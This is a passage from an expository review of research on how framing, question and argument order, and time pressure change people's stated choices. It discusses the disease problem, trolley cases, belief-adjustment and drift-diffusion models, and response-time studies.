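| "None" outcome left out | 200 saved, or 1/3 chance 600 saved | 37% | 400 die, or 2/3 chance 600 die | 30% |
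| Emphasis reversed | 400 not saved, or 1/3 chance 600 saved | 62% | 200 do not die, or 2/3 chance 600 die | 21% |
| Complete | 200 saved and 400 not saved, or 1/3 chance 600 saved and 2/3 chance none saved | 25% | 200 do not die and 400 die, or 1/3 chance none die and 2/3 chance 600 die | 35% |

The results fit fuzzy-trace theory's prediction. The gap grew from 24 to 71 points when the gamble's description mentioned only the "none" outcome, and there was no ordinary framing effect when that outcome was missing. Tombu and Mandel's explicated valence account is simpler and also works well. Under this account, people prefer an option described with only good news to one described with both good and bad news, and prefer either of these to one described with only bad news. This explains why reversing the emphasis made people gamble far more often in the gain frame than in the loss frame, the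 opposite of the usual effect.

The most important result for description invariance is that people still chose the gamble 10 percentage points more often in the loss frame when the descriptions were complete. Complete descriptions mention the same outcomes in both frames, so neither theory in its usual form predicts a difference. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, had already found an effect with complete descriptions in samples of 906 people online and 521 students. Most earlier studies found none, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants in that condition, so they could easily have missed a gap of this size.

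DeKay suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", even next to the complete figures. A version of the valence account that allows for this left no significant framing effect unexplained. DeKay hadn't planned this version in advance, but it also worked best on DeKay and Dou's earlier data.

Mandel argued in 2014 that many people have good reason to choose differently in the two frames, because they read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". On that reading, the sure program might save more than 200, which makes it better than a gamble that saves 200 on average. If they also read "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die", the sure program might save fewer than 200, which makes it worse than the gamble. Mandel found that these readings were common and were associated with framing effects.

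This probably explains part of the effect, but it can't explain all of it. Some effect remains even when the descriptions are complete, which leaves no room to read the numbers as "at least". McKenzie and colleagues add that people show similar effects with money, and it is hard to believe they read a sure gain of $240 as a gain of at least $240. The original disease problem also stated that the estimates were exact.

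### What listeners learn from a speaker's wording

Even if two descriptions of the same thing are exact and complete, a listener can learn something from which one the speaker chooses. McKenzie and colleagues call this information leakage. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are informationally equivalent only if a listener would learn the same relevant things from either. Logically equivalent descriptions often don't meet this second standard, because speakers don't choose their words at random.

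Sher and McKenzie showed in 2006 that two equivalent descriptions can convey different information. They gave participants two plastic cups, one full of water and one empty, and asked them to pour water from one into the other, then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the table. By then both cups held the same amount. Participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full, so "half empty" suggests that the cup used to be fuller. In another experiment, Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team's record to a manager. People who had read about an excellent team were more likely to report its successes than people who had read about a poor one. A manager who hears about successes can therefore reasonably infer that the speaker thinks well of the team.

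Leong and colleagues tested whether inferences like these are enough to produce a framing effect. They divided 414 students into three sets:

- One set rated a high-school basketball player who either "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60% of his shots". The average ratings were 4.93 and 3.42 out of 10.
- Another set read the same descriptions, but estimated how often a typical player scores. Their average was 42% after reading "made" and 49% after reading "missed", so the "missed" wording made the player look worse by comparison.
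- The remaining students each received one of these estimates as background information, along with a description that gave both the player's made and missed shots. Those whose estimate came from a "made" reader gave an average rating of 5.50, and the others gave 4.46.

The last set of students never saw a one-sided description of the player, but their ratings still differed by about two-thirds as much as those in the ordinary experiment. This fraction may overstate the role of inference in everyday framing, because these students were given the typical score in writing and didn't have to work it out from a hint.

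If people use the wording to fill a gap in their knowledge, those who already know the typical score should be less affected. In a second experiment, Leong and colleagues described a professional prospect as either making 60% of his free throws or missing 40%, which is poor by professional standards. The estimated gap in ratings between the two wordings was 2.27 points for people who got every question wrong in a basketball quiz and 0.56 for those who got every question right. Basketball knowledge made no difference to the same people's ratings of the medical treatment. In an unplanned analysis, however, the pattern appeared only among women, and men showed no framing effect about basketball, whatever their quiz score.

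A stricter test is to change how much people can infer from the wording. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six experiments with 1,211 participants. Some limited the speaker's freedom to choose the wording, so the choice revealed less. Others made the speaker a competitor instead of a collaborator, so the listener had less reason to trust any hint. Both changes should weaken the framing effect if it depends on leaked information. Competition consistently weakened it, but limiting the speaker's freedom did so only occasionally. People evidently respond to the speaker's motives, but they don't reliably discount wording that the speaker had little choice about. They may have learned that wording is usually informative and keep treating it that way when it isn't.

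Phrasing can change people's answers by changing their beliefs, so an unstable answer does not necessarily show a weak preference. Suppose a patient rates a treatment highly after one doctor says that 85% of patients survive, and less highly after another says that 15% die. The patient may have inferred that the first doctor thinks the treatment is better than the alternatives and that the second thinks it is worse. If so, the ratings changed because the patient's beliefs about the treatment changed. They would also change if the doctors gave their opinions openly, and nobody would then conclude that the patient had only a weak preference for staying alive. Participants in an experiment who make the same inference are wrong, because the researcher assigns the wording at random, but they usually cannot know that.

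Many people think it makes sense to be influenced by a speaker's choice between equivalent phrasings. McKenzie and colleagues described a doctor who could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick, and used a pie chart to show participants that the figures were equivalent. Just over half still thought it was in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of words. Arguments for and against this view made no significant difference.

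### Framing effects that leaked information doesn't explain

Information leakage is a good explanation of many attribute framing effects, but nobody has shown that it explains the disease problem, which describes both programs in the same frame. A speaker who talks about lives saved may be hinting at optimism, but optimism about both programs is no reason to prefer the sure one. McKenzie and colleagues, who defend the leakage account, say that the evidence needed to extend it to risky choices doesn't exist yet. The lung-cancer experiment raises the same difficulty, because it gave the figures for surgery and radiation either both as survival or both as death.

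Frisch applied Tversky and Kahneman's test of reflection to people whose answers had switched between the two versions of the disease problem. In one experiment 69% of them agreed that both versions should get the same answer, and in another 47% did. The rest didn't think they had made an error. *Description invariance* (Fisher, 2023) questions the test itself. Someone who sees only one version may naturally read "200" as "at least 200", then read it as "exactly 200" when both versions are side by side. The second reading doesn't show that the first was unreasonable. This objection is weaker against the 10-point gap that remained with complete descriptions, where there was much less to misread. In another defence, McKenzie and colleagues argue that a person whose values don't rank the two programs may choose either one without error.

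None of these defences works for one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. They asked 150 people to make two decisions, presented together. In one, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the other, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Most people (73%) made both choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. It is $10 better whatever happens, but only 3% picked it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the two combinations with the sums already done, all of them chose the better one. A similar pair of decisions, played for real money, gave similar results to the original pair. McKenzie and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices can lead to errors of this kind, though they doubt this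 happens often outside the laboratory.

This experiment is a problem for anyone who infers the strength of a preference from the consistency of choices. The better combination is worth only $10 more, which is little compared with the sums at risk. Yet everyone chose it when the comparison was easy, and hardly anyone did when they had to add up the outcomes themselves. In random utility terms, the difference in money stayed the same but became much harder to see.

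In the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman gave both programs the same expected result, 200 survivors, so a person who cares only about the average number of survivors has no preference between them and can choose either without inconsistency. Some switching may therefore reflect a near-tie that the experimenters created. A near-tie can't explain all of the switching, because the effect also held up in a large study that Kühberger describes, which varied the stakes, probabilities and subject matter and included options with unequal expected results. The average gap in that study was about 26 points.

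Someone who switches answers when the framing changes may have a small margin or may be unusually sensitive to wording, and a single pair of answers can't distinguish the two. With DeKay's complete descriptions, the loss frame moved the overall margin by roughly half a unit on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the wording moved everyone by that amount, the people who switched would mostly be those with small margins. But McDonald and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the averages whether everyone is slightly susceptible to framing or a few people are highly susceptible.

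## Does the order of questions, options and arguments change the answer?

People often answer differently when the wording stays the same and only the order changes. A researcher can reorder the options within a question, the questions within a survey, or the arguments people hear before they answer. Swapping two options adds no information, so by description invariance it shouldn't change the answer. The order of questions or arguments is harder to call irrelevant, because an earlier one can change what a person knows or has in mind when they reach the next.

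### Options that people see and options that they hear

In 1984, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, handed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. About two-thirds of people saw the list in its usual order and the rest saw it in reverse. Krosnick and Alwin reported in 1987 that 66% of people picked honesty when it was third on the list, and 48% did when it was third from the end. Good manners was picked by 26% when it was first, as in the usual order, and by 10% when it was last. The interviewers didn't hand out the cards entirely at random, but Krosnick and Alwin thought this had probably made the effect look smaller.

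A primacy effect is an advantage for whatever comes first. Krosnick and Alwin's explanation was that people reading a list think hardest about the early items and are still preoccupied with them when they reach the later ones. Thinking about an option mostly brings up reasons to choose it, so the early items collect more support. Many people also satisfice, which means they stop at the first acceptable answer, because missing a better one in a survey has no consequences for them.

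The same habits should favour the last option when an interviewer reads the options aloud. Each new option interrupts any thinking about the one before it, but respondents can think about the last option in the silence that follows. It is also the freshest in memory. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, tested this with 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys that varied the order of two options. On average, an option gained 2.2 percentage points when it came last (a recency effect). About 19% of the experiments showed a statistically significant recency effect. Another 2% showed a significant primacy effect, which favours the first option, but that is no more than we would expect by chance.

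If opinion is evenly divided, the average shift of 2.2 points moves the Bradley–Terry margin by only about 0.09. The effect was 2.9 points among people who hadn't finished high school and 0.6 among those who had been to college. It was also larger for difficult questions, mostly among people with less education, and for options that were whole sentences instead of single words.

Recency effects also depended on the form of the question. "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" sounds complete after the first sentence, so some people may form a view before they hear either option. Questions like this had weaker recency effects than questions beginning "Which of the following", which make it clear that options are coming. Holbrook and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove people answered the first type more carefully. Some may have favoured the first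 option and others the last, so that the two effects cancelled out in the total.

These patterns suggest that option order affects answers mainly through how much effort people make and how well they understand the question. A person can care deeply about an issue and still lose track of a long sentence read over the telephone. In the child-qualities experiment, order had almost no effect when people went on to name the three *least* important qualities, because by then they knew the list. Krosnick and Alwin also found that some people consistently favoured self-direction (good judgment, curiosity) and others conformity (obedience, manners). Each quality reflected this contrast to the same degree in both orders, so the order of the card changed which qualities people named but apparently not the broader value behind their choices.

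### Earlier questions and professional philosophers

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one, as pollsters have found with questions about abortion. Some of the most striking examples come from moral philosophy, where order affected even experts' answers.

In the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push someone in front of the boxcar. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, asked philosophers and others to rate how good or bad each action was. The table shows how many people gave both actions the same rating.

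| Respondents | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialised or were competent in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People tended to condemn Push whether they read it first or second, but they tended to accept Switch if they read it first and condemn it if they read it after Push. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argued that, as a general pattern, order changes judgments only of actions that people normally accept, and only when an action they reject comes immediately before. If so, people's judgments of Switch are much less stable than their judgments of Push.

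The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. When the researchers also ordered a second pair of cases to shift opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%.

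Some of the philosophers may have answered carelessly or had no settled opinion, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, ran a new study with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The median time spent on the first case doubled from 49 to 98 seconds, but the order effect didn't shrink. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first.

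Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem, and those who claimed expertise on it, were affected by the order of the cases as much as the rest. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who gave both cases the same rating rose from 26% in one order to 56% in the other, compared with 42% to 52% among the other philosophers, though this difference between the groups may be due to chance. In a later test of five well-known biases, expert ethicists did slightly better than laypeople, but some of the biases still affected them.

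The effect of order on principles did not replicate in the 2015 study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading Push first. So we should be much more confident that order changes philosophers' judgments of cases than that it changes the principles they endorse.

The same participants also answered two questions modelled on the disease problem, one about lives saved and one about deaths. Philosophers were as susceptible to the wording as everyone else. On the first question they saw, 79% chose the gamble if it was about deaths and 32% if it was about lives saved. Both versions produced a more even split when they came second, perhaps because people tried to be consistent with the answer they had just given. Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" does not easily explain this change,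 since the words were the same in either position.

### When a changed answer is a reasonable update

An order effect may reflect learning rather than a mistake. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish "updating effects" from "genuine ordering effects". In an updating effect, people judge a case differently because they have already seen another one. They may have learned something from it, as a student may learn from working through a similar problem. In a genuine ordering effect, people who have all seen the same material judge differently because they saw it in different orders. Horne and Livengood argue that an updating effect alone gives us no reason to distrust a judgment. If it did, we would also have to distrust memory, perception, testimony and careful reasoning, since earlier experience affects all of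 them.

By this standard, most of the trolley evidence could be updating. Someone who reads Push first judges Switch with both cases in mind, but someone who reads Switch first hasn't seen Push yet. That person might want to re-rate Switch after reading Push, but the researchers didn't ask for a second rating. The question about double effect came after both cases, so it properly tested for genuine ordering, and its result is the one that failed to replicate.

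Still, updating is less plausible for philosophers than for beginners. In the 2015 study, 77% of the philosophers already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine, so it is hard to see what they could have learned from one more case. The first case may have reminded them of a consideration they would otherwise have neglected. But then their answer to Switch depends on whether something has recently reminded them of it, which is a kind of instability even if each answer is reasonable.

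Moreira and de Barros (2021) give a mathematical version of the updating account. They treat each question as a small experiment in which people examine their own beliefs. If a person thinks two questions are related, answering one provides evidence about the other. Reversing the order changes the evidence the person has when answering each question, so even someone who follows the rules of probability can show an order effect.

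### Which argument wins, the first or the last?

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, describes how people might revise an opinion as evidence arrives. Let $S$ be the person's current opinion, from 0 (completely against) to 1 (completely in favour), and let $s$ be the strength of the next item of evidence. In a simple version of the model, the new opinion is

$$S + s(1-S) \quad \text{after a favourable item}$$

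$$S - sS \quad \text{after an unfavourable item}$$

A favourable item moves the person a fixed fraction of the way to 1, and an unfavourable item moves them a fixed fraction of the way to 0. The further they are from an extreme, the further an item can move them towards it.

Suppose a person's opinion starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they hear a favourable and an unfavourable argument, each with strength 0.4. The favourable argument moves their opinion 40% of the way to 1, and the unfavourable one moves it 40% of the way to 0. If the favourable argument comes first, their opinion rises to 0.7 and then falls to 0.42. If the unfavourable one comes first, their opinion falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.58. The second argument has the larger effect in both cases because the first increases the distance over which the second's 40% is calculated.

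If the favourable argument has strength $a$ and the unfavourable one has strength $b$, the difference between the two final opinions is

$$\big[(1-b)S + a\big(1-(1-b)S\big)\big] - (1-b)\big[S+a(1-S)\big] = ab$$

In the example, the gap is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The starting opinion cancels out, so the model predicts the same gap for someone who starts at 0.5 as for someone who starts at 0.9. If both arguments are favourable, order makes no difference.

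The order of arguments would not affect a person who followed Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. Each argument would multiply the odds by some number, and multiplication gives the same result in any order. If one argument raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, an equally strong argument on the other side would return it to 0.5.

The belief-adjustment model predicts that either the first or the last item can have more influence, depending on the task. Hogarth and Einhorn expected the first item to have more influence when people hear a short series of simple items and judge only once, at the end, because people may settle on an early impression and adjust it too little for what follows. For complicated material, such as the evidence in a trial, they expected the last item to have more influence even if people judge only once. Combining everything from memory takes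 a lot of effort, so people rely on what they heard most recently.

The predictions about step-by-step judgments have held up fairly well. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency effects when pieces of evidence conflicted, and larger effects when the conflict was greater, as the formula implies. The effects persisted after training meant to help people understand the task.

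The prediction about complicated evidence did worse when Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested it with an invented murder case. Their 159 participants read four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence, with either side first. Some judged the probability of guilt after every piece, and their final judgments averaged 67% if the prosecution went last and 48% if the defence did. Others read each side's evidence all at once and judged after each side. The order didn't significantly affect their final judgments.

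In a second experiment, 93 participants judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. The averages were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Samples this small could miss a modest recency effect, but the results don't support the idea that the last side always wins in complicated cases. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge the evidence as a whole build a coherent story from it, which depends less on the order in which they received the evidence.

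At each step, people's new judgments roughly followed Bayes' rule, given their previous judgment and how likely they thought the new evidence would be if the defendant were guilty or innocent. Yet the rule should give the same final judgment in either order. The order probably mattered because people judged the strength of the same evidence differently depending on what they had already heard, although small departures from the rule at each step could also have added up.

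Studies of mock jurors have found both primacy, where earlier evidence has more influence, and recency, where later evidence does. Researchers don't agree on when to expect each. According to Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006), Hastie and Park associated primacy with opinions formed as information arrives and recency with opinions formed later from memory. Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency when people state an opinion at every step. Both views may be right if stating an opinion each time draws attention to the latest item, while people who form an impression without stating it start to interpret later items in its light. This matters for courts because they differ in which side speaks last. In England it is the defence, while in American federal trials the prosecution gets a final rebuttal.

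### The order in which people think of reasons

Order can matter even when nobody presents any arguments, because people have to think of their own reasons in some order. According to query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan published in 2007, people construct a preference by answering a series of questions one at a time, such as "Why would I want this?" and "Why wouldn't I?" They think of more reasons in answer to the first question than the second, partly because they tire and partly because recalling reasons on one side makes opposing reasons harder to recall.

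Johnson, Häubl and Keinan used this to explain the endowment effect, in which people ask a higher price to sell something than they would pay to buy it. According to query theory, sellers first ask themselves why the object is worth having and buyers first ask why it isn't, so they recall different facts about it even if both know the same ones. The usual explanation is loss aversion, since sellers think of giving up the object as a loss.

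To test this, the researchers asked people to list their thoughts while deciding on a price. They scored each list on a scale from 1 (all the thoughts that raised the object's value came first) to −1 (all the thoughts that lowered it came first). Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. This fits the theory's claim that sellers think of the attractions earlier than buyers do, but buyers also tended to start with the attractions, which does not quite match the theory.

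This correlation doesn't show that the order of thoughts affects the price, since people might decide on a price and then list reasons for it. A stronger test reversed the order, for example by asking sellers to think first of reasons *not* to own the object. The gap between buying and selling prices then shrank or disappeared. Loss aversion alone doesn't easily explain this, because a seller still loses the object whichever reasons come to mind first.

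In query theory, the first reasons have more influence, while in the belief-adjustment model the last ones usually do. Both can be right because they describe different situations. Query theory is about reasons people recall themselves, and the first ones recalled can keep later ones from coming to mind. The belief-adjustment model is about evidence people are given, as in a trial, where an opposing lawyer presents the other side's evidence whether or not the jurors would have thought of it.

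### Two orders, two opinions

If order affects the outcome, two people can start with the same opinion, receive the same information and end up disagreeing. In the belief-adjustment example, with two arguments of strength 0.4, anyone who starts between about 0.28 and 0.72 ends up in favour if the favourable argument comes last and against if it comes first. Someone who starts at 0.9 ends at 0.56 or 0.72, so they remain in favour either way.

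Both kinds of people move by 0.16 when the order is reversed. In this model, the size of the shift depends on how strong the arguments are, not on how firmly the person leaned at the start. We can learn something about that initial leaning from whether the person changes sides, but only if we know the result of both orders. With only one order, we can't tell whether an opinion of 0.58 is a settled view or would have been 0.42 with the arguments reversed.

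We can't retest the same person with the arguments in the other order, because they have already heard both. Survey researchers instead give different people different orders, and Holbrook and colleagues recommend doing so routinely. This balances the effect of order in the group's average, but each person's answer still depends on the order they were given.

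## What does time to think change?

A deadline can change people's answers, most clearly when it leaves them too little time to look at both options. Without a deadline, people tend to decide slowly when they only slightly prefer one option, so their response time is some evidence of how strong their preference is.

More time to think doesn't always make answers more stable. It didn't reduce the order effect in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley cases, though people there already had enough time. Most other experiments on the subject have hurried people rather than giving them more time.

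### Framing effects under a one-second deadline

In *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016) asked 195 students to make choices about imaginary money. In one, a student received $78 and could keep $20 for certain or take a gamble with a 26% chance of keeping all $78 and a 74% chance of losing it. The loss frame described the same sure option as "Lose $58". The students made 72 such choices in each frame with no time limit, and the same choices again with one second for each.

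In this experiment the hurried and unhurried rounds also had different instructions, and only the unhurried rounds showed students what they had won. Guo and colleagues removed these differences in two smaller experiments, which paid small amounts of real money. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson later repeated the first experiment while tracking eye movements (*Time to Pay Attention?*, 2021). The table shows how often people chose the gamble.

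| Experiment | Time limit | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 195 people | None | 40% | 59% | 19 |
| | 1 second | 31% | 65% | 34 |
| Guo and colleagues, 13 people over four sessions | None | 54% | 66% | 13 |
| | 1.25 seconds | 49% | 68% | 18 |
| Guo and colleagues, 52 people | 3 seconds | 58% | 62% | 4 |
| | 1 second | 51% | 65% | 14 |
| Roberts and colleagues, 45 people | None | 52% | 64% | 12 |
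| | 1 second | 34% | 64% | 30 |

The framing effect grew under a deadline in every experiment. In the largest one, the percentages moved away from 50% in both frames, whereas we would expect them to move towards 50% if haste only made people choose more randomly. The deadline must therefore have changed what people based their choices on.

Eye movements suggest that time pressure changes people's choices because they often don't look at both options. With one second to choose, people looked at only one of the two options on 54% of trials, compared with 12% when they had no time limit, and they nearly always chose the option they had looked at. This explanation is simpler than the popular one, in which a fast, emotional system produces framing effects and slower reasoning corrects them if it has time.

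The frame affected which option people looked at first. The sure option appeared as a disc in a single colour, which stood for gains in one frame and losses in the other. People could see this without looking directly at the disc. In the gain frame, the deadline made them more likely to look at the sure option first. In the loss frame, it changed neither where they looked first nor what they chose. This match between looking and choosing is good evidence for Roberts and colleagues' explanation, but they didn't control where people looked, so they can't rule out that something else affected both.

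People under time pressure were also more likely to stop after seeing only the first option if it was worth a lot, except when it was a sure loss. This is a sensible way to meet a deadline, but someone who has seen only one of two options hasn't compared them, so their choice is poor evidence of which they prefer, let alone by how much.

Time pressure doesn't always increase framing effects. In 1993, Svenson and Benson gave people 40 seconds for choices that included the disease problem, and the deadline reduced the framing effect. Roberts and colleagues suggest that format may explain the difference, because time pressure has tended to increase framing effects in experiments that use pictures and reduce them in those that rely on text. One possible reason is that people can miss the frame when they skim a paragraph but see little else when they glance at two coloured discs.

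### Does haste make people generous?

In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak proposed that people are often cooperative by habit and become more selfish when they stop to think. To test this, they put people in groups of four and gave each person $4 to keep or contribute to a common project. They doubled all contributions and divided the total equally, so a person who contributed a dollar got back only 50 cents of it, though the group as a whole gained. Some participants had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds.

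Among participants who kept to these limits, the hurried ones contributed 15 percentage points more of their money. But about half of the people with a deadline missed it, and this analysis left them out. With everyone included, the difference was 9 points and could have been due to chance.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. This time 66% of those with a deadline missed it, while 7.5% of those told to wait answered too soon. Among people who kept to the time limits, hurried participants contributed 10 points more than the others, but among all participants they contributed 0.4 points less.

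Leaving people out can create a difference even if the deadline has no effect on anyone. Suppose half of all participants decide quickly and give $3, and the other half decide slowly and give $2, whatever their instructions. The average is $2.50 in both groups. If we then remove everyone who missed the deadline, only the quick half of the hurried group remains, and its average rises to $3. The other group stays at $2.50, because even quick people can wait ten seconds when told to. The deadline now seems to have made people 50 cents more generous. The analysis that includes everyone avoids this problem, because chance alone decided who was in each group.

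Rand replied in *Reflections on the Time Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report* (2017) that this analysis could hide a real effect, since most of the hurried group missed the deadline. The results allow for an average difference of up to 1.86 points. If the deadline affected only the 34% who met it, the effect on them could be as large as 1.86 ÷ 0.34, or about 5.5 points.

However, the deadline seems to have hurried many of the people who missed it too. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the group with a deadline took 12 to 15 seconds on average, including late answers, while the other group took 22 to 34. If the people who answered late also felt the pressure, the true effect is probably smaller than 5.5 points. Rand also suggested that the on-screen timers, which the original experiment didn't have, may have confused or annoyed people who ran out of time and made them less generous.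 That would hide a real effect, but Rand thought of it only after seeing the results. A ten-second deadline probably has little or no effect on cooperation in this game.

### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to explain both what people choose and how long they take, and we can use it to describe the effect of haste more exactly. In this model, a person choosing between A and B gathers noisy evidence a little at a time. The evidence sometimes points the wrong way, but on average the running total moves towards the preferred option at a speed $v$, called the drift. The larger the margin, the faster the drift. The total starts at zero, and the person chooses A if it reaches $+a$ or B if it reaches $-a$. A hurried person uses a smaller $a$ than a cautious one.

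Suppose the person prefers A, and measure everything in units that make the noise equal to 1. Then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2va}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(va)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(va)$, equals the chance of choosing A minus the chance of choosing B here. The table gives four examples, with time in arbitrary units.

| Drift $v$ | Caution $a$ | Chooses A | Changes answer if asked again | Mean time |
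|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 21% | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 48% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 39% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 39% | 0.92 |

The first two people are equally cautious, but the second has a much weaker preference and so is slower and less consistent. The third has the same preference as the first but is in a hurry. With $a$ halved, this person's answer changes 39% of the time instead of 21%, so haste can make a firm preference look unstable.

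The formula for $P(A)$ is the Bradley–Terry formula with a margin of $2va$. A margin estimated from choices is therefore a product of how strongly people prefer an option and how carefully they chose. Choices alone can't separate the two. For example, the third and fourth people make the same choices on average, although one has twice the drift.

Response times can separate them, because the fourth person takes four times as long as the third. If we know how often someone chooses A and their mean time $T$, we can solve the two equations for the drift:

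$$v = \sqrt{\frac{(2P-1)\,\ln\!\big(P/(1-P)\big)}{2T}}$$

For $P = 0.73$, this gives a drift of 1 when $T = 0.23$ and 0.5 when $T = 0.92$. In a real experiment, we would first have to subtract the time spent on things such as reading the question and pressing the button. The drift would still be relative to the noise, because we chose units that made the noise 1.

A smaller $a$ can't fully explain Guo and colleagues' results, because it always brings choices closer to 50%, and most choices in their experiments moved away from 50%. In the model's terms, the deadline must also have changed the drift or given one option a head start, as might happen if people looked at that option first and never looked at the other.

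### Are fast answers intuitive?

Researchers have often taken a fast answer as a sign of intuition and a slow one as a sign of reflection. But in the drift-diffusion model, an answer can also be fast because the person found the choice easy. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, showed how easily researchers can confuse these two explanations.

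In one experiment, 25 people made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous way to divide money with a stranger. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. People chose the selfish option 64% of the time, so it was probably the easier choice more often, and the time difference may not mean that people are selfish by instinct. Krajbich and colleagues estimated how much each person cared about the stranger's money and used this to calculate a margin for every choice. At any given margin, selfish and generous choices took about equally long.

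They then deliberately reversed the pattern with Rand, Greene and Nowak's contribution game. Each of 175 people played three versions, in which every unit of money contributed returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units to every group member, including the contributor. Contributing a unit therefore lost a player 0.7 units in the first version but only 0.1 in the last.

| Return to each member per unit | Average contribution | Faster half gave | Slower half gave |
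|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The difference in the middle row could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. People who decided quickly gave less when giving was a bad deal and more when it was a good one. If generosity were simply the faster, more intuitive response, they should have given more in every version. *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (Evans, Dillon and Rand, 2015) similarly concluded that response times in such games reflect how conflicted people feel. People who contributed an intermediate amount took longer than those who gave everything or nothing.

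This may also explain the misleading 10-point difference in the 21-laboratory replication. In 18 of the laboratories, both groups gave more than half their money on average, so generous people probably found the choice easier and made it faster. Removing late answers would then remove the less generous people. Removing them raised the hurried group's average contribution by about 12 points in those 18 laboratories, but by only about 2 in the other three, where people gave slightly less than half. These results fit the explanation, though three laboratories are too few to settle the matter.

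Rand argued against selection because the 10-point difference remained after adjusting for people's trust in others, experience with such games and other traits. Those measures don't record how easy each person found the choice, so selection could still explain the difference. Krajbich and colleagues criticize researchers who let people answer at their own pace and then label the fast answers intuitive. They don't claim that their results establish what deadlines do.

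### Can response times reveal the margin?

If small margins make people slow, we might be able to infer margins from response times. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested this with choices about risk, about money now or later, and about sharing money. In all three, people were slowest when the options were about equally good to them, judging by their other choices.

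Slow answers were also less stable. In two of the experiments, people faced each choice twice. When choosing between $25 now and a larger sum later, they took a median of 1.36 seconds over first answers they later reversed and 1.17 seconds over those they repeated. For choices about gambles, the times were 2.36 and 1.40 seconds. Slowness predicted reversals even after Konovalov and Krajbich allowed for the estimated margin. This fits the kidney studies, where people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice.

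Even one response time can help show how strong a preference is. In another experiment, 61 people first decided whether to accept a gamble with an equal chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50, and 44 refused. Their refusals alone don't show who disliked the gamble most, but those who refused faster tended to be more averse to losses across all 30 choices. The correlation was 0.43, so a single response time is a useful but far from precise measure of loss aversion.

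Konovalov and Krajbich also estimated preferences without looking at what people chose. They took the slowest tenth of each person's answers, assumed the person valued the options in those questions almost equally, and calculated what preferences would make that true. Across four measures of preference, these estimates had correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 with estimates based on choices.

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) proved that response times can sometimes reveal a preference that choices alone cannot. They began with a known problem for random utility models. How often someone chooses each option doesn't show which one they prefer on average unless we assume something about the shape of the noise.

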